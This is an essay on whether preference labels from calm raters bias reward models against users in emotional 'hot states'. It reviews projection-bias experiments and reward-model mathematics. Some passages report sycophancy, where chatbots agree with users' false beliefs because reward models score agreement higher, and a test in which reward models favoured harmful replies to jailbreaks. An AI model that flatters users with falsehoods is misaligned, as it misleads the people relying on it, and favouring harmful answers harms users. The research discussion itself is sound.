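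*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes how closely such patterns resemble human emotions, which also change attention, motivation and how quickly people decide. The shift can affect the model's replies even if there is no feeling behind it. In one prompt, a user writes that they have stopped talking to most people because only the AI understands them. The earlier version's reply describes being honoured by the user's trust before raising a concern, while the finished version's reply starts with the concern.

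One would expect this change if calm raters had rewarded restrained answers, but it does not show that they did. Post-training combines several methods, and Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model only before and after the whole process, so they could not tell which method caused the change. They suggest that training may have pushed the model away from both flattery and defensive hostility. Anthropic could have pursued that aim whether or not its raters were calm.

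The direction of the shift also fits poorly with the idea that models simply copy their raters' moods. Crowd workers mostly report pleasant moods, so a model that copied them would have become more cheerful, but this one became gloomier. Raters could still influence a model in other ways, for example by preferring sober replies to bad news even when they are cheerful themselves.

Finally, the measurements cover the tone of the assistant's replies, while calm-state bias is about what users want from them. Someone having a panic attack may want the steadiest reply available. If frightened people had rated the answers, they might have pushed the model in the same direction.

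## How judgments differ between calm and hot states

Loewenstein describes a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski in which a majority of pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth. None reversed that decision before labour began, but most did once they were in labour and began to feel pain, including women who had given birth before.

Calm-state bias depends on calm raters misjudging what people in hot states want. Loewenstein argued that such mistakes are common. In his account, people's current drives and emotions influence their choices too much, and people give too little weight to those they will feel later, felt in the past or see in somebody else. Experiments on hunger, sexual arousal, pain and craving mostly support him, though many are small and some related findings have failed to replicate.

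### Projection bias

Economists call this error projection bias. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, wrote it as a formula for how people predict the utility of something, meaning how much it will be worth to them:

predicted utility = (1 − a) × utility in the future state + a × utility in the present state

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the bias. At 0, a person correctly predicts what they will want later, and at 1, they expect to want exactly what they want now. In between, they know which way their wants will change but underestimate how much.

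Suppose relief is worth 10 to someone in pain and 2 to the same person when calm, and that a, the weight their predictions give to its current value, is 0.4. When calm, they predict that relief will be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 when they are in pain, which is too low. When in pain, they predict that it will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 when they are calm, which is too high. In both states, they make the same kind of mistake, predicting a value too close to the current one.

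A preference label records only which of two replies is better, so an underestimate doesn't always change it. For example, a rater who predicts other people's wants by the same formula might compare a reply that brings quick relief with a full explanation. The relief is worth 10 to the user, but the rater predicts 6.8. If the explanation is worth 5, the rater still picks the relief. If it is worth 8, the rater picks the explanation, although the user would rather have the relief. The label is wrong only when the explanation is worth between 6.8 and 10. If raters behave like this, calm-state bias should mostly affect fairly close comparisons.

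The formula is deliberately simple. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that it uses the same a for every state, so a person who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would have to be equally bad at predicting what they would want in either condition. A value of a estimated from a hunger experiment is therefore weak evidence about the value for panic.

### Hunger

Hunger is a demanding test of the theory because people have been hungry thousands of times and ought to know how it affects them. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose fruit, a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts to receive a week later. They chose either right after lunch or in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry, and the snack would arrive at one of the same two times. The table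 shows how many people in each group of 50 chose something other than fruit.

| | Hungry when the snack arrives | Full when the snack arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for their future hunger, but not enough. Among those who would be hungry when the snack arrived, the share choosing junk food was 22 percentage points lower if they were full when they chose. Among those who would be full, it was 16 points higher if they were hungry when they chose. In the formula, these gaps correspond to an a of about 0.42 for people who were full when they chose and 0.31 for those who were hungry. These values are only a rough guide because they use percentages of people in place of utilities.

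Read and van Leeuwen concluded that the gap was about the same size in both directions, but groups of 50 are too small to reveal a modest difference between the two. Time of day is also an imperfect measure of hunger, because people may be more tired in the late afternoon than after lunch. *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps* (Fisher and Rangel, 2014) tested the same question with money. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for a snack they would eat when hungry.

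In the second stage of the Amsterdam study, a week later, the researchers brought all the snacks and let people choose again. Most of those who had picked fruit switched to junk food, and hardly anyone switched the other way. About half of the choices made in advance had been unhealthy, compared with roughly 83% on the day. That gap was larger than the difference between hungry and full people on the day, which was only about 14 percentage points.

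Even people who were hungry on both occasions took less fruit than they had planned. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that these people knew what they would want and were trying to impose some self-control on their future selves. If so, putting raters in the same state as users would not be enough to reproduce what users choose, because a hungry rater who compares two replies about snacking is not about to eat the snack.

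Broader claims about hunger have held up less well. In 2006, Ditto and colleagues reported that people who could smell freshly baked cookies paid less attention to the odds when deciding whether to take a risk, and other researchers often cited this as evidence that hunger increases risk-taking. In *An appetite for risk?*, Festjens, Bruyneel and Dewitte found no extra risk-taking when the chance of losing was high, in one test with food at stake and another with money.

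*No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues* reports two replications that found no sign that hunger made food cues more distracting. It suggests that hunger induced in the laboratory may be too mild or too brief to affect attention much. The evidence that hunger changes which foods people choose is stronger than the evidence for wider effects such as distraction. A rater who has skipped lunch might therefore label diet advice differently, but there is little reason to expect their other labels to change.

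### Sexual arousal

In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) studied sexual arousal, a more intense state. They recruited 35 male students at the University of California, Berkeley, to answer questions about sex on a laptop at home. The students answered in their ordinary state in one condition and while masturbating to erotic photographs in the other, where the program accepted answers only when they rated their arousal at 75% or higher. The main comparison covers the 24 students who completed both conditions, at least a day apart. Answers ran from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes".

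| Question | Calm | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Would you always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history you didn't know? | 88 | 69 |
| Would you use a condom even if you were afraid she might change her mind while you fetched it? | 86 | 60 |
| Would you keep trying to have sex after your date says "no"? | 20 | 45 |
| Can a woman still get pregnant if you pull out before ejaculating? | 92 | 92 |
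| Can a woman who is a good friend give you a sexually transmitted disease? | 86 | 89 |

When aroused, students gave very different answers about what they would do than when they were calm, but almost the same answers about the facts. They apparently knew the risks just as well but gave them less weight.

Experiencing arousal did not seem to improve students' later calm answers. Twelve students had a calm session, then an aroused one, then another calm one, and their answers in the two calm sessions were statistically indistinguishable. If the aroused session had taught them how differently they would feel, their answers in the second calm session should have moved towards their aroused ones. However, twelve people are too few to rule out a small change.

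The study has serious weaknesses, several of which Ariely and Loewenstein acknowledge. They observed no behaviour, so they could not tell whether the calm or the aroused answers better predicted what the students would do. They relied on the students to report their own arousal, and included no women.

Imhoff and Schmidt add in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal* that the aroused students had a harder task, because they had to switch between the photographs, an arousal scale and the questions. A distracted person may click at random, and random answers average about 50. On the questions where arousal should have raised the answers, calm students averaged 36 and aroused students 53, so random clicking could account for the increase. It explains the two factual questions poorly, though, since it should have pulled those answers down from around 90.

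In two experiments, Imhoff and Schmidt had men and women (84 in the first, 86 in the second) listen to erotic or neutral stories and then rate how likely they were to do various things. Arousal raised the ratings for uninhibited sexual behaviour in both sexes but had no effect on ratings for other uninhibited behaviour. This result excludes people whose reported arousal did not fit their group. With them included, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant.

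*Love on the Brain*, a thesis that attempted to replicate the Berkeley study with 91 men and women, also reports that arousal affects sexual decisions, but less than the original study found. This result supports the direction of the original finding more than its size.

Evidence conflicts on whether arousal affects decisions unrelated to sex. Kim and Zauberman (2013) found that sexual cues made people more impatient for money because the wait seemed longer to them. Crosby (2021) describes two blackjack studies that linked arousal or attractive faces to risk-taking. The effect was stronger in men in the first study but did not differ between men and women in the second.

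Loewenstein had expected narrower effects. In his account, a hungry person becomes short-sighted about food but makes the same choices about money as anyone else, as long as the money can't buy food. If he is right, a panicking user's wishes should differ most from their calm ones for replies about the panic, and much less for replies about a spreadsheet.

### Pain, craving and illness

Studies of pain and craving are closer to the states that calm-state bias mainly concerns. In one experiment that Read and van Leeuwen describe, people who had not yet put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Ariely and Loewenstein cite a study of heroin addicts who regularly received a substitute drug as maintenance treatment. The researchers asked them how much they valued an extra dose that they would receive a week later. Those who had just taken their regular dose valued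 the extra one about half as highly as those asked an hour earlier, before taking theirs. Although these patients had long experience of craving, a single dose apparently changed how much they valued the drug they would receive the following week.

Healthy people make the opposite mistake about long-term illness: they overestimate how bad life with it will be. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people without kidney disease expected life on dialysis to rate 0.39 on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. This too fits projection bias, because the healthy people underestimated how much their feelings would adapt.

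A calm, healthy rater might therefore underestimate how badly someone with a kidney stone wants relief tonight and overestimate how miserable someone is after years of dialysis. Making every reply about illness more sympathetic would help the first user and could annoy the second.

### Judging on someone else's behalf

Most of these experiments asked people about themselves, whereas raters judge what strangers want. Loewenstein and colleagues review an experiment with coffee mugs that is closer to the rater's position. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000) gave mugs to some participants, who wanted $6.37 on average to sell them. Participants without a mug would pay $1.85. Each group then guessed the other's price and earned a reward for accuracy. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39.

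Both groups adjusted their guesses in the right direction, but by only a little over half as much as they should have. In the formula, this corresponds to an a of about 0.46 for the owners and 0.44 for the buyers. Owning a mug is not a hot state, so these numbers may not apply to pain or panic. Still, the results show that people can misjudge what someone in a different position wants, even when the difference is simple and they have a financial reason to guess correctly.

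A rater in a hot state might make a different mistake. According to Loewenstein, people who feel a drive or emotion tend to imagine that others feel it too, while people who decide for someone else tend to give little weight to that person's feelings. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) tested the first idea with people who were about to exercise or had just finished. Those who had finished, and were warm and thirsty, expected thirst to bother them more if they were ever lost without food or water, and they expected the same for other people. Similarly, a rater who is desperate for a break could see impatience in a user's message and pick the shorter reply.

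*What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) reports a related effect on moral judgment. The researchers asked people to judge interrogation methods while feeling a mild version of the pain involved, such as holding an arm in ice water while judging the use of cold. These people were more likely than people who were not in pain to call the method torture. The researchers concluded that people who were not in pain underestimated how painful the methods were. But nobody in the experiments had undergone the real methods, so it is hard to say how accurate even the people in pain were.

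This result is among the most relevant to preference labels because raters also judge what is harmful or acceptable. If it carries over to rating, calm raters might be too tolerant of a reply that tells someone in severe pain to wait until morning. The people in the experiment felt the same kind of pain they were judging, so the result doesn't suggest that every kind of discomfort would make a rater stricter.

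### Imagining the user's state

A developer could, at almost no cost, tell calm raters to imagine that they are the user. In the example with relief, a rater who ignores the user's pain values relief at 2, and one who imagines the pain but has an a of 0.4 values it at 6.8. The true value is 10, so the instruction would remove 4.8 of the 8 points of error.

The remaining error is harder to remove. The office workers in Amsterdam knew when their snack would arrive and could work out that they would be hungry, and the people guessing mug prices had an incentive to think about the other side. Both groups still adjusted too little. Raters told to imagine the user's state would mostly be doing what these people were already doing.

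Recruiting raters who have been in the state may help less than expected. Women who had given birth before still changed their minds about anaesthesia, and the heroin patients knew craving well. In Loewenstein's view, people remember facts about a painful experience better than the sensation, which would explain this. Someone who has had panic attacks could still report facts such as how hard it was to read a long message with a racing heart.

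Specific information may work better than a general appeal to empathy. Loewenstein and colleagues describe research by Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2003), who got healthy people to think more carefully about how patients adapt to illness. In some cases, this brought their estimates of patients' quality of life closer to what patients reported. Trying to stop people from focusing too narrowly on the disability made the estimates worse. Explaining to raters what panicking people can and can't take in might therefore be more useful than asking them to imagine panicking, but this is a guess based on research about chronic illness.

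Raters also have to infer the user's state, which participants in most of these experiments already knew. A terrified person may write a short, polite question, and a person who writes in capital letters may be joking. Brady and colleagues found that readers saw more outrage in tweets than the writers reported, which suggests that raters could overestimate some hot states. A rater who vividly imagines the wrong state could make worse judgments than one who ignores the user's state.

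### Emotions unrelated to the task

The studies above mostly concern feelings that are relevant to the choice, such as hunger when choosing food. Incidental emotions, which are unrelated to the choice, often have much smaller effects. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined the results of experiments in which researchers disgusted people, for instance with an unpleasant smell or taste, and then asked them to judge unrelated wrongdoing.

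Disgust made the judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't, and after Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the average effect was close to zero.

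The analysis covers only disgust, so incidental fear or anger could have stronger effects. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that a bad smell in the office or an irritating commute would change many preference labels. The case for calm-state bias depends mainly on integral emotion, such as a user's fear about the symptoms they are describing.

### Which preference labels could change

Calm and hot judgments most plausibly differ by a large amount when the user's state relates to the subject of the message and the replies offer different trade-offs. Someone in severe pain may accept more drowsiness from a painkiller than a calm rater would accept for them. A person craving a cigarette may prefer a reply that suggests cutting down over one that tells them to hold out. An angry person who wants help with a message to their sister may prefer the harsher of two drafts. These examples are extrapolations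 from experiments on other choices, because no known study has compared how people judge chatbot replies in and out of such states.

Labels for code and factual questions should change much less. A program passes or fails its tests regardless of how the programmer feels, and the Berkeley students gave nearly the same factual answers in both states. People in hot states can still make factual mistakes, such as misreading a sentence in a panic, but these mistakes don't reflect a change in preference.

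Many comparisons involve both facts and preferences. A programmer who has been stuck for three hours may want only the corrected line, while a calm rater prefers the reply that also explains the mistake, though both could agree about which code works. In the message about numb hands and a racing heart, the advice on chest pain is correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's state, but whether it should come first and how much should follow it might depend on that state. If raters scored accuracy separately from overall preference, researchers could check whether only the preference score changes with state.

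In *Hunger induced changes in food choice* (2010), hungry and full people chose between pairs of snacks that differed in taste, portion size and waiting time, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. The same design could work with pairs of chatbot replies that differ in length, tone and level of detail.

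## How the mix of states enters a reward model

A reward model receives no information about how people felt when they chose. If calm and frightened people choose differently, the model fits a single set of scores to both groups' choices.

There is strong mathematical support for the premise that a reward model inherits the mix of emotional states among the people who labeled its data. The size of the effect in real systems is unknown, because no known study has trained reward models on labels from people in known emotional states.

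### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links comparisons to scores. It assumes that every reply has a score, and that the further one reply is ahead of another, the more likely raters are to choose it:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The gap is A's score minus B's. When the gap is 0, raters choose A half the time. When it is 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and when it is 2, 88%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices, so if 60% of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41.

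A rater's choice depends only on the gap between how much they like each reply, so some changes in their state don't affect the labels. A rater with toothache who likes both replies less by the same amount still makes the same choice. The toothache changes the labels only if it affects the rater's opinion of one reply more than the other, for example by making long replies harder to get through.

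If 60% of choices favour A, the gap is 0.41 whether every rater leans slightly towards A or 60% of raters would always choose A and 40% would always choose B.

### Averaging over states

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this model to raters whose states vary. Each state has its own scores, and the reward model fits the average over all of them. In the simplest case, raters are either in their usual state or in a shifted one:

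average probability of choosing A = p0 + f × d

Here, p0 is the probability in the usual state, f is the share of labels given in the shifted state, and d is how much that state changes the probability. Suppose raters normally split evenly between two replies, a fifth of the labels come from raters in the shifted state, and that state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. The average probability is then 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53, and the gap moves from 0 to about 0.12.

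This looks negligible, but the next stage of training can enlarge it. By how much depends on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With ideal training, a change in the gap multiplies the odds of A (how often the chatbot produces A for each time it produces B) by this factor:

e^(change in gap / penalty strength)

A change of 0.12 raises the odds of A by only 13% at a penalty strength of 1, but more than triples them at a strength of 0.1. Real training is less exact, because one reward model has to fit many pairs of replies at once and the chatbot never reaches the ideal solution.

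Collecting more labels does not reduce this shift and may not make it much easier to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of raters in the same group. These raters would estimate the average only about as precisely as 48 independent raters.

Developers often test whether a reward model predicts labels they set aside from training, but this check could also miss the shift. If the same raters produced those labels in the same states as the training labels, a model that has learned their bias will predict them well.

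Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed this argument for strained raters, not calm ones, and they report no measurements of f or d. They expect strained raters to favour immediate comfort and unconditional validation, which would make chatbots more comforting to distressed users. Calm raters might have the opposite effect. The formula allows for both effects because d can be positive or negative, but it doesn't determine which effect occurs.

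### A reversal

For calm-state bias, p0 can stand for the choice calm people make and f for the share of labels from people in a hot state. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A user writes that they froze in a job interview and will never find work now. Of two possible replies, one frankly corrects the exaggeration and the other offers comfort. Some people send this message while calm and a little rueful, and others send the same words in the middle of a panic. Calm people prefer the correction with probability 0.6, and people in a hot state prefer it with probability 0.1. People in a hot state provide 5% of the labels but make up 40% of the users who send the message.

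| | Labels in the dataset (5% hot) | Choices of the users themselves (40% hot) |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference for the correction | 0.575 | 0.40 |
| Reward gap, correction minus comfort | +0.30 | −0.41 |
| Corrections after training | 65% | 31% |

The last row assumes that the chatbot initially gives each reply half the time and that the penalty strength is 0.5. The odds of a correction are then about 4.1 times higher with the actual labels than if the labels had matched the users. The raters did nothing wrong in this example, and the reward model fits their choices perfectly.

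The error in the average preference is the difference between the two shares of hot states, multiplied by d: (0.05 − 0.40) × (−0.5) = 0.175. If either factor is close to zero, the bias almost disappears. If only 10% of users were in a hot state, the odds would differ by a factor of about 1.2, and both columns would favour the correction. The preference reverses only when more than 20% of users are in a hot state.

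A reversal also requires people in hot and calm states to disagree strongly. If people in a hot state chose the correction with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the average probability would be 0.59 in the dataset and 0.52 among users, so the correction would be preferred in both.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a related bias, sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. They prove that the change from training depends on the reward gap and also on how often the original model produces each kind of reply. In the interview example, suppose the chatbot gives the correction 99% of the time before training. After training, it would do so 99.5% of the time with the actual labels and 97.8% of the time with labels that matched the users. The odds of a correction still differ by a factor of 4.1, but few users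 would notice the difference.

Matching the labels to the users would not satisfy everyone either. Most users are calm and prefer the correction, but the chatbot would now comfort them more often than not. Only a reward model that takes the user's state as an input could serve both groups.

### Messages that reveal the user's state

Many messages reveal how the writer feels, such as the one about numb hands and a racing heart. A reward model can learn to score replies to these messages differently from replies to a question about tax.

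In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained reward models on a dataset in which raters had judged some replies by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They wanted to hide from the models which criterion applied, but the models could infer it because the two sets of messages looked different. The researchers had to relabel half of the data to prevent this.

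Recognising distress does not remove calm-state bias, because the reward model learns what calm raters think a frightened person should get.

Suppose the message in the interview example makes it obvious that the writer is panicking. The panicking users' own choices would give the correction a gap of −2.2, which means they would choose it 10% of the time. Raters who judged entirely by their own calm preference would give it a gap of +0.41. If the raters instead follow the projection bias formula, with predictions that lie 40% of the way from the user's preference to their own, their gap would be 0.6 × (−2.2) + 0.4 × 0.41, or about −1.16. They would then choose the correction 24% of the time.

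The raters underestimate the users' preference for comfort but still get its direction right. With the same assumptions as before, the trained chatbot would give the correction 9% of the time. Labels from the users themselves would reduce that to 1%. The raters would favour the correction only if their predictions lay more than 84% of the way from the users' preference to their own. The experiments with snacks and coffee mugs imply values of roughly 30% to 46%.

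A reversal is therefore less likely when the message makes the user's state clear, unless the users' own preference is weak. It is more likely when a frightened person writes a short, composed question and the rater has no reason to suspect panic. This is an inference from the formula, not a finding about real raters.

Developers could close the gap by asking the people who wrote the messages to label the replies, but Shapira and colleagues suspect that this would make sycophancy worse, because a user with a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that agrees with it, while a separate rater may not share the belief. They did not test this conjecture.

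### When labels from hot states are missing

Survey researchers often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Developers could do the same with preference labels if they had recorded the raters' states. In the interview example, 5% of the labels come from raters in hot states, but 40% of users are in hot states, so each hot label would count eight times and each calm label about 0.63 times. The weighted average would be 0.40, the same as among the users.

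Reweighting the labels makes the result less precise, even when it corrects the bias. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels come from people in a hot state, and those 50 are given 40% of the total weight. By the standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 labels would give about the same precision as 280 equally weighted ones. A few careless or unusual raters among the 50 could also shift the result considerably.

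Reweighting can't help if the dataset has no labels from people in a hot state. If 60% of users are calm and calm people choose the correction 60% of the time, the average among all users could be anywhere from 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, if people in a hot state never want the correction, to 0.36 + 0.4 = 0.76, if they always want it. The data therefore can't show which reply most users prefer, and more calm labels wouldn't narrow the range.

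A trained reward model scores every reply, even when its data contain no evidence about people in a hot state. Using those scores for such people means assuming that they want what the raters chose for them. Developers can replace this assumption with another, such as a correction based on the size of projection bias in experiments, but the evidence for it would have to come from outside the dataset.

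Hot labels don't solve the problem if they concern the wrong messages. For example, if a company collected thumbs-down ratings from furious customers of an online shop, giving those ratings more weight would reveal more about angry people with late parcels, but nothing about someone with kidney pain. People who can rate replies during a hot state may also have a milder form of it than those who can't, and reweighting their ratings can't reveal what the others would have chosen.

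*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the general problem as low overlap between the hidden factors that affect people's choices. Developers often collect preference data from messages that users happened to write, so a user's goals influence both what they ask and how they rate the answer. Changes to the reward model can only partly solve this problem. The paper recommends targeted data collection that deliberately controls the hidden factors.

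### How strong preferences get lost

Even a dataset with the right share of hot labels would not make the reward model rank replies by their average benefit to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model "hidden context", a definition that fits a rater's state. They proved that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally common, training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options.

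This example, also with invented numbers, has three replies to the message about numb hands and a racing heart. Of the raters, 70% are calm and 30% are in a hot state. Each rater chooses whichever reply is worth more to them.

| Reply | Worth to calm people | Worth to people in a hot state | Average worth | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full page on panic attacks | 6 | 0 | 4.2 | 70% |
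| Short reply with breathing advice | 5 | 10 | 6.5 | 65% |
| Only a phone number | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 15% |

The short reply is worth the most on average, but the reward model would rank the full page first because each choice counts once, however strong the preference behind it. Calm people only slightly prefer the page, while people in a hot state very strongly prefer the short reply.

The ranking also depends on which replies the developer compares. Suppose the phone number made up half of the sampled replies instead of a third. The short reply always beats the phone number, so it would win 77% of its comparisons, while the page would still win 70%. The short reply would come first, although nobody's preferences had changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that this sensitivity remains even with unlimited data. In the paper's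 test using a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car, a modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed which answer ranked first.

In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Standard training favours the medium summary, although the long and short ones are both worth more on average. A chatbot trained on feedback from both calm and panicking people might similarly learn to write half-page replies that are too long to read during a panic attack and too short to be useful the next day.

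Developers can't recover a reply's average worth from the same labels, however they analyse them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example that can be restated in terms of hot and calm states. Suppose half of the raters are calm and half are in a hot state. In the first case, a comforting reply is worth 3 points more than a frank one to people in a hot state and 1 point less to calm people, so it is better on average. In the second, it is worth 1 point more to people in a hot state and 3 points less to calm people, so it is worse on average. In both cases, the raters in a hot state choose the comforting reply and the calm raters choose the frank one, so the labels are identical. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to a much wider range of assumptions about how people choose, as long as the labels are anonymous.

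In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also criticise common training methods for assuming that all annotators have the same preferences and for relying on choices between two options.

The problem does not arise when the hidden differences are random and follow the same pattern for every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average worth then give the same ranking. Ordinary lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but a panic attack does not if it makes long replies much less useful and short ones much more useful.

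Giving less weight to strong preferences is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Someone craving a cigarette might value a reply that encourages them to smoke far above every alternative, and a system that maximised average value could produce that reply.

### Evidence from trained models

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how a hidden mixture of labels affects a language-based reward model. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 on labels for helpfulness, labels for harmlessness, or both. They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are messages designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful reply.

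The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of the pairs, and the one trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The model trained on both did so in 25.1%, roughly in the middle. This is good evidence that reward models reflect a mix of hidden influences on the labels. But asking raters to judge by a different criterion changes their choices much more reliably than a mood would, and GPT-3.5 rather than human raters supplied the new labels for half of the data.

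Shapira and colleagues tested the later step, from scores to behaviour. For questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot generate several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Small differences in score can therefore shift a chatbot's answers in a predictable direction. The experiment did not vary the raters, so it can't show where the differences came from.

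The closest experiment on the conditions in which people choose is in *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 981 people on Prolific to pick four films from a list and promised them a link to watch one. Each film came with a stranger's recommendation, under a randomly assigned name that suggested the stranger's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and an unobtrusive timer. The others had five minutes, a warning that this was not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

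Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, and hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely. The researchers then trained one recommendation algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same people, whose choices neither algorithm had used. The difference carried over into the algorithms. The one trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

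A second experiment with 753 white men gave a less clear result. The preference for their own group was 0.5 points when hurried and 0.8 when not, and neither figure was statistically significant. The algorithms still ranked the participants' own group higher, by 3.3 places after hurried choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and can make a small bias larger and easier to detect. This explanation may be right, but the algorithm trained on the hurried choices was more biased even though those choices were slightly less biased than the unhurried ones, so the experiment offers only weak support for the idea that haste was responsible.

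The researchers also looked for the pattern on Facebook. In a survey, users said they put less thought into interacting with News Feed posts than into adding friends from the People You May Know list. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts the user had rated equally interesting. The researchers detected no such difference in People You May Know. In India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims, they found a difference of 1.11 places in the News Feed and again detected none in People You May Know. These results fit the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers could not inspect either one.

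The timer imposed haste, which is not an emotion, but it may also have caused emotion, since a few participants called it stressful or said it made them anxious. The experiment can't separate the effects of haste from those of emotion. Participants also chose films for themselves, unlike raters, who choose replies for strangers.

Agan and colleagues worried that algorithms learn too much from quick, automatic choices and too little from considered ones, which is the opposite of calm-state bias. For convenience, they treated considered choices as people's preferences, but acknowledged that there is no definitive way to know what someone truly prefers.

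## When a calm preference is the right target

A dataset produced mostly by calm people is biased only if its developer was aiming at something other than calm people's preferences. In the interview example, the dataset gave the frank correction a reward gap of +0.30. That gap has the wrong sign if the target is the users' own choices, which gave −0.41. But calm people's choices alone would give +0.41, so if the target is calm preferences, the dataset is off by only 0.11, and that error comes from the 5% of labels that people in a hot state provided.

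The fourth premise therefore needs an argument about whose judgment should count. The case for relying on calm judgments is good when the consequences of a choice outlast the hot state, but weaker when the choice depends on how bad or good the state itself is.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents about how their models should behave that give weight to what people would want on reflection. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the announcement, calls it a crucial part of training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks the model to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". It says acceptable forms of reliance "are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user may want a working script without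 learning how to write one.

Reflective endorsement is only one of several considerations in the constitution. Anthropic also wants the model to attend to what users are asking for right now, respect their decisions about their own lives, and avoid paternalism.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behavior. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised it on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that faithfulness means trying to understand what people want and value rather than obeying them literally, and using judgment when that understanding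 is incomplete. More specifically, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection.

Checking with the user may not reveal their calm preference. If a furious user requests an insulting message and the chatbot asks whether they are sure, they are probably still furious when they answer. Anthropic's phrase "would endorse" raises a different problem, because the person usually hasn't made that judgment yet. A rater or a model has to predict it, and may be wrong for the same reasons that calm people misjudge hot states.

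Both companies acknowledge that their models do not fully live up to these documents. The documents are still good evidence that neither company simply wants to satisfy whatever users feel at the moment, so both may welcome some of the difference between calm raters and users in hot states.

### The case for calm judgments

Calm preferences tend to last longer than hot ones. Someone who is calm all day will probably answer a question the same way at breakfast and in the evening, while a wish that comes with a panic attack may be gone in twenty minutes. A system that followed every short-lived wish would keep reversing its advice. But a preference can also last because nothing has tested it. The women in the childbirth study consistently preferred to avoid anaesthesia until labour began to hurt. A hot preference can also be stable, if a person wants the same thing in every panic attack.

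Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, consider a similar rule, that policymakers should follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. They point out that there are several ways to count what is usual. A plan to save money looks the same from every earlier date, which favours the plan, but the person may face the temptation to spend far more often than they sit down to plan. They also note that a rare situation can be a good one for making decisions, because people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete.

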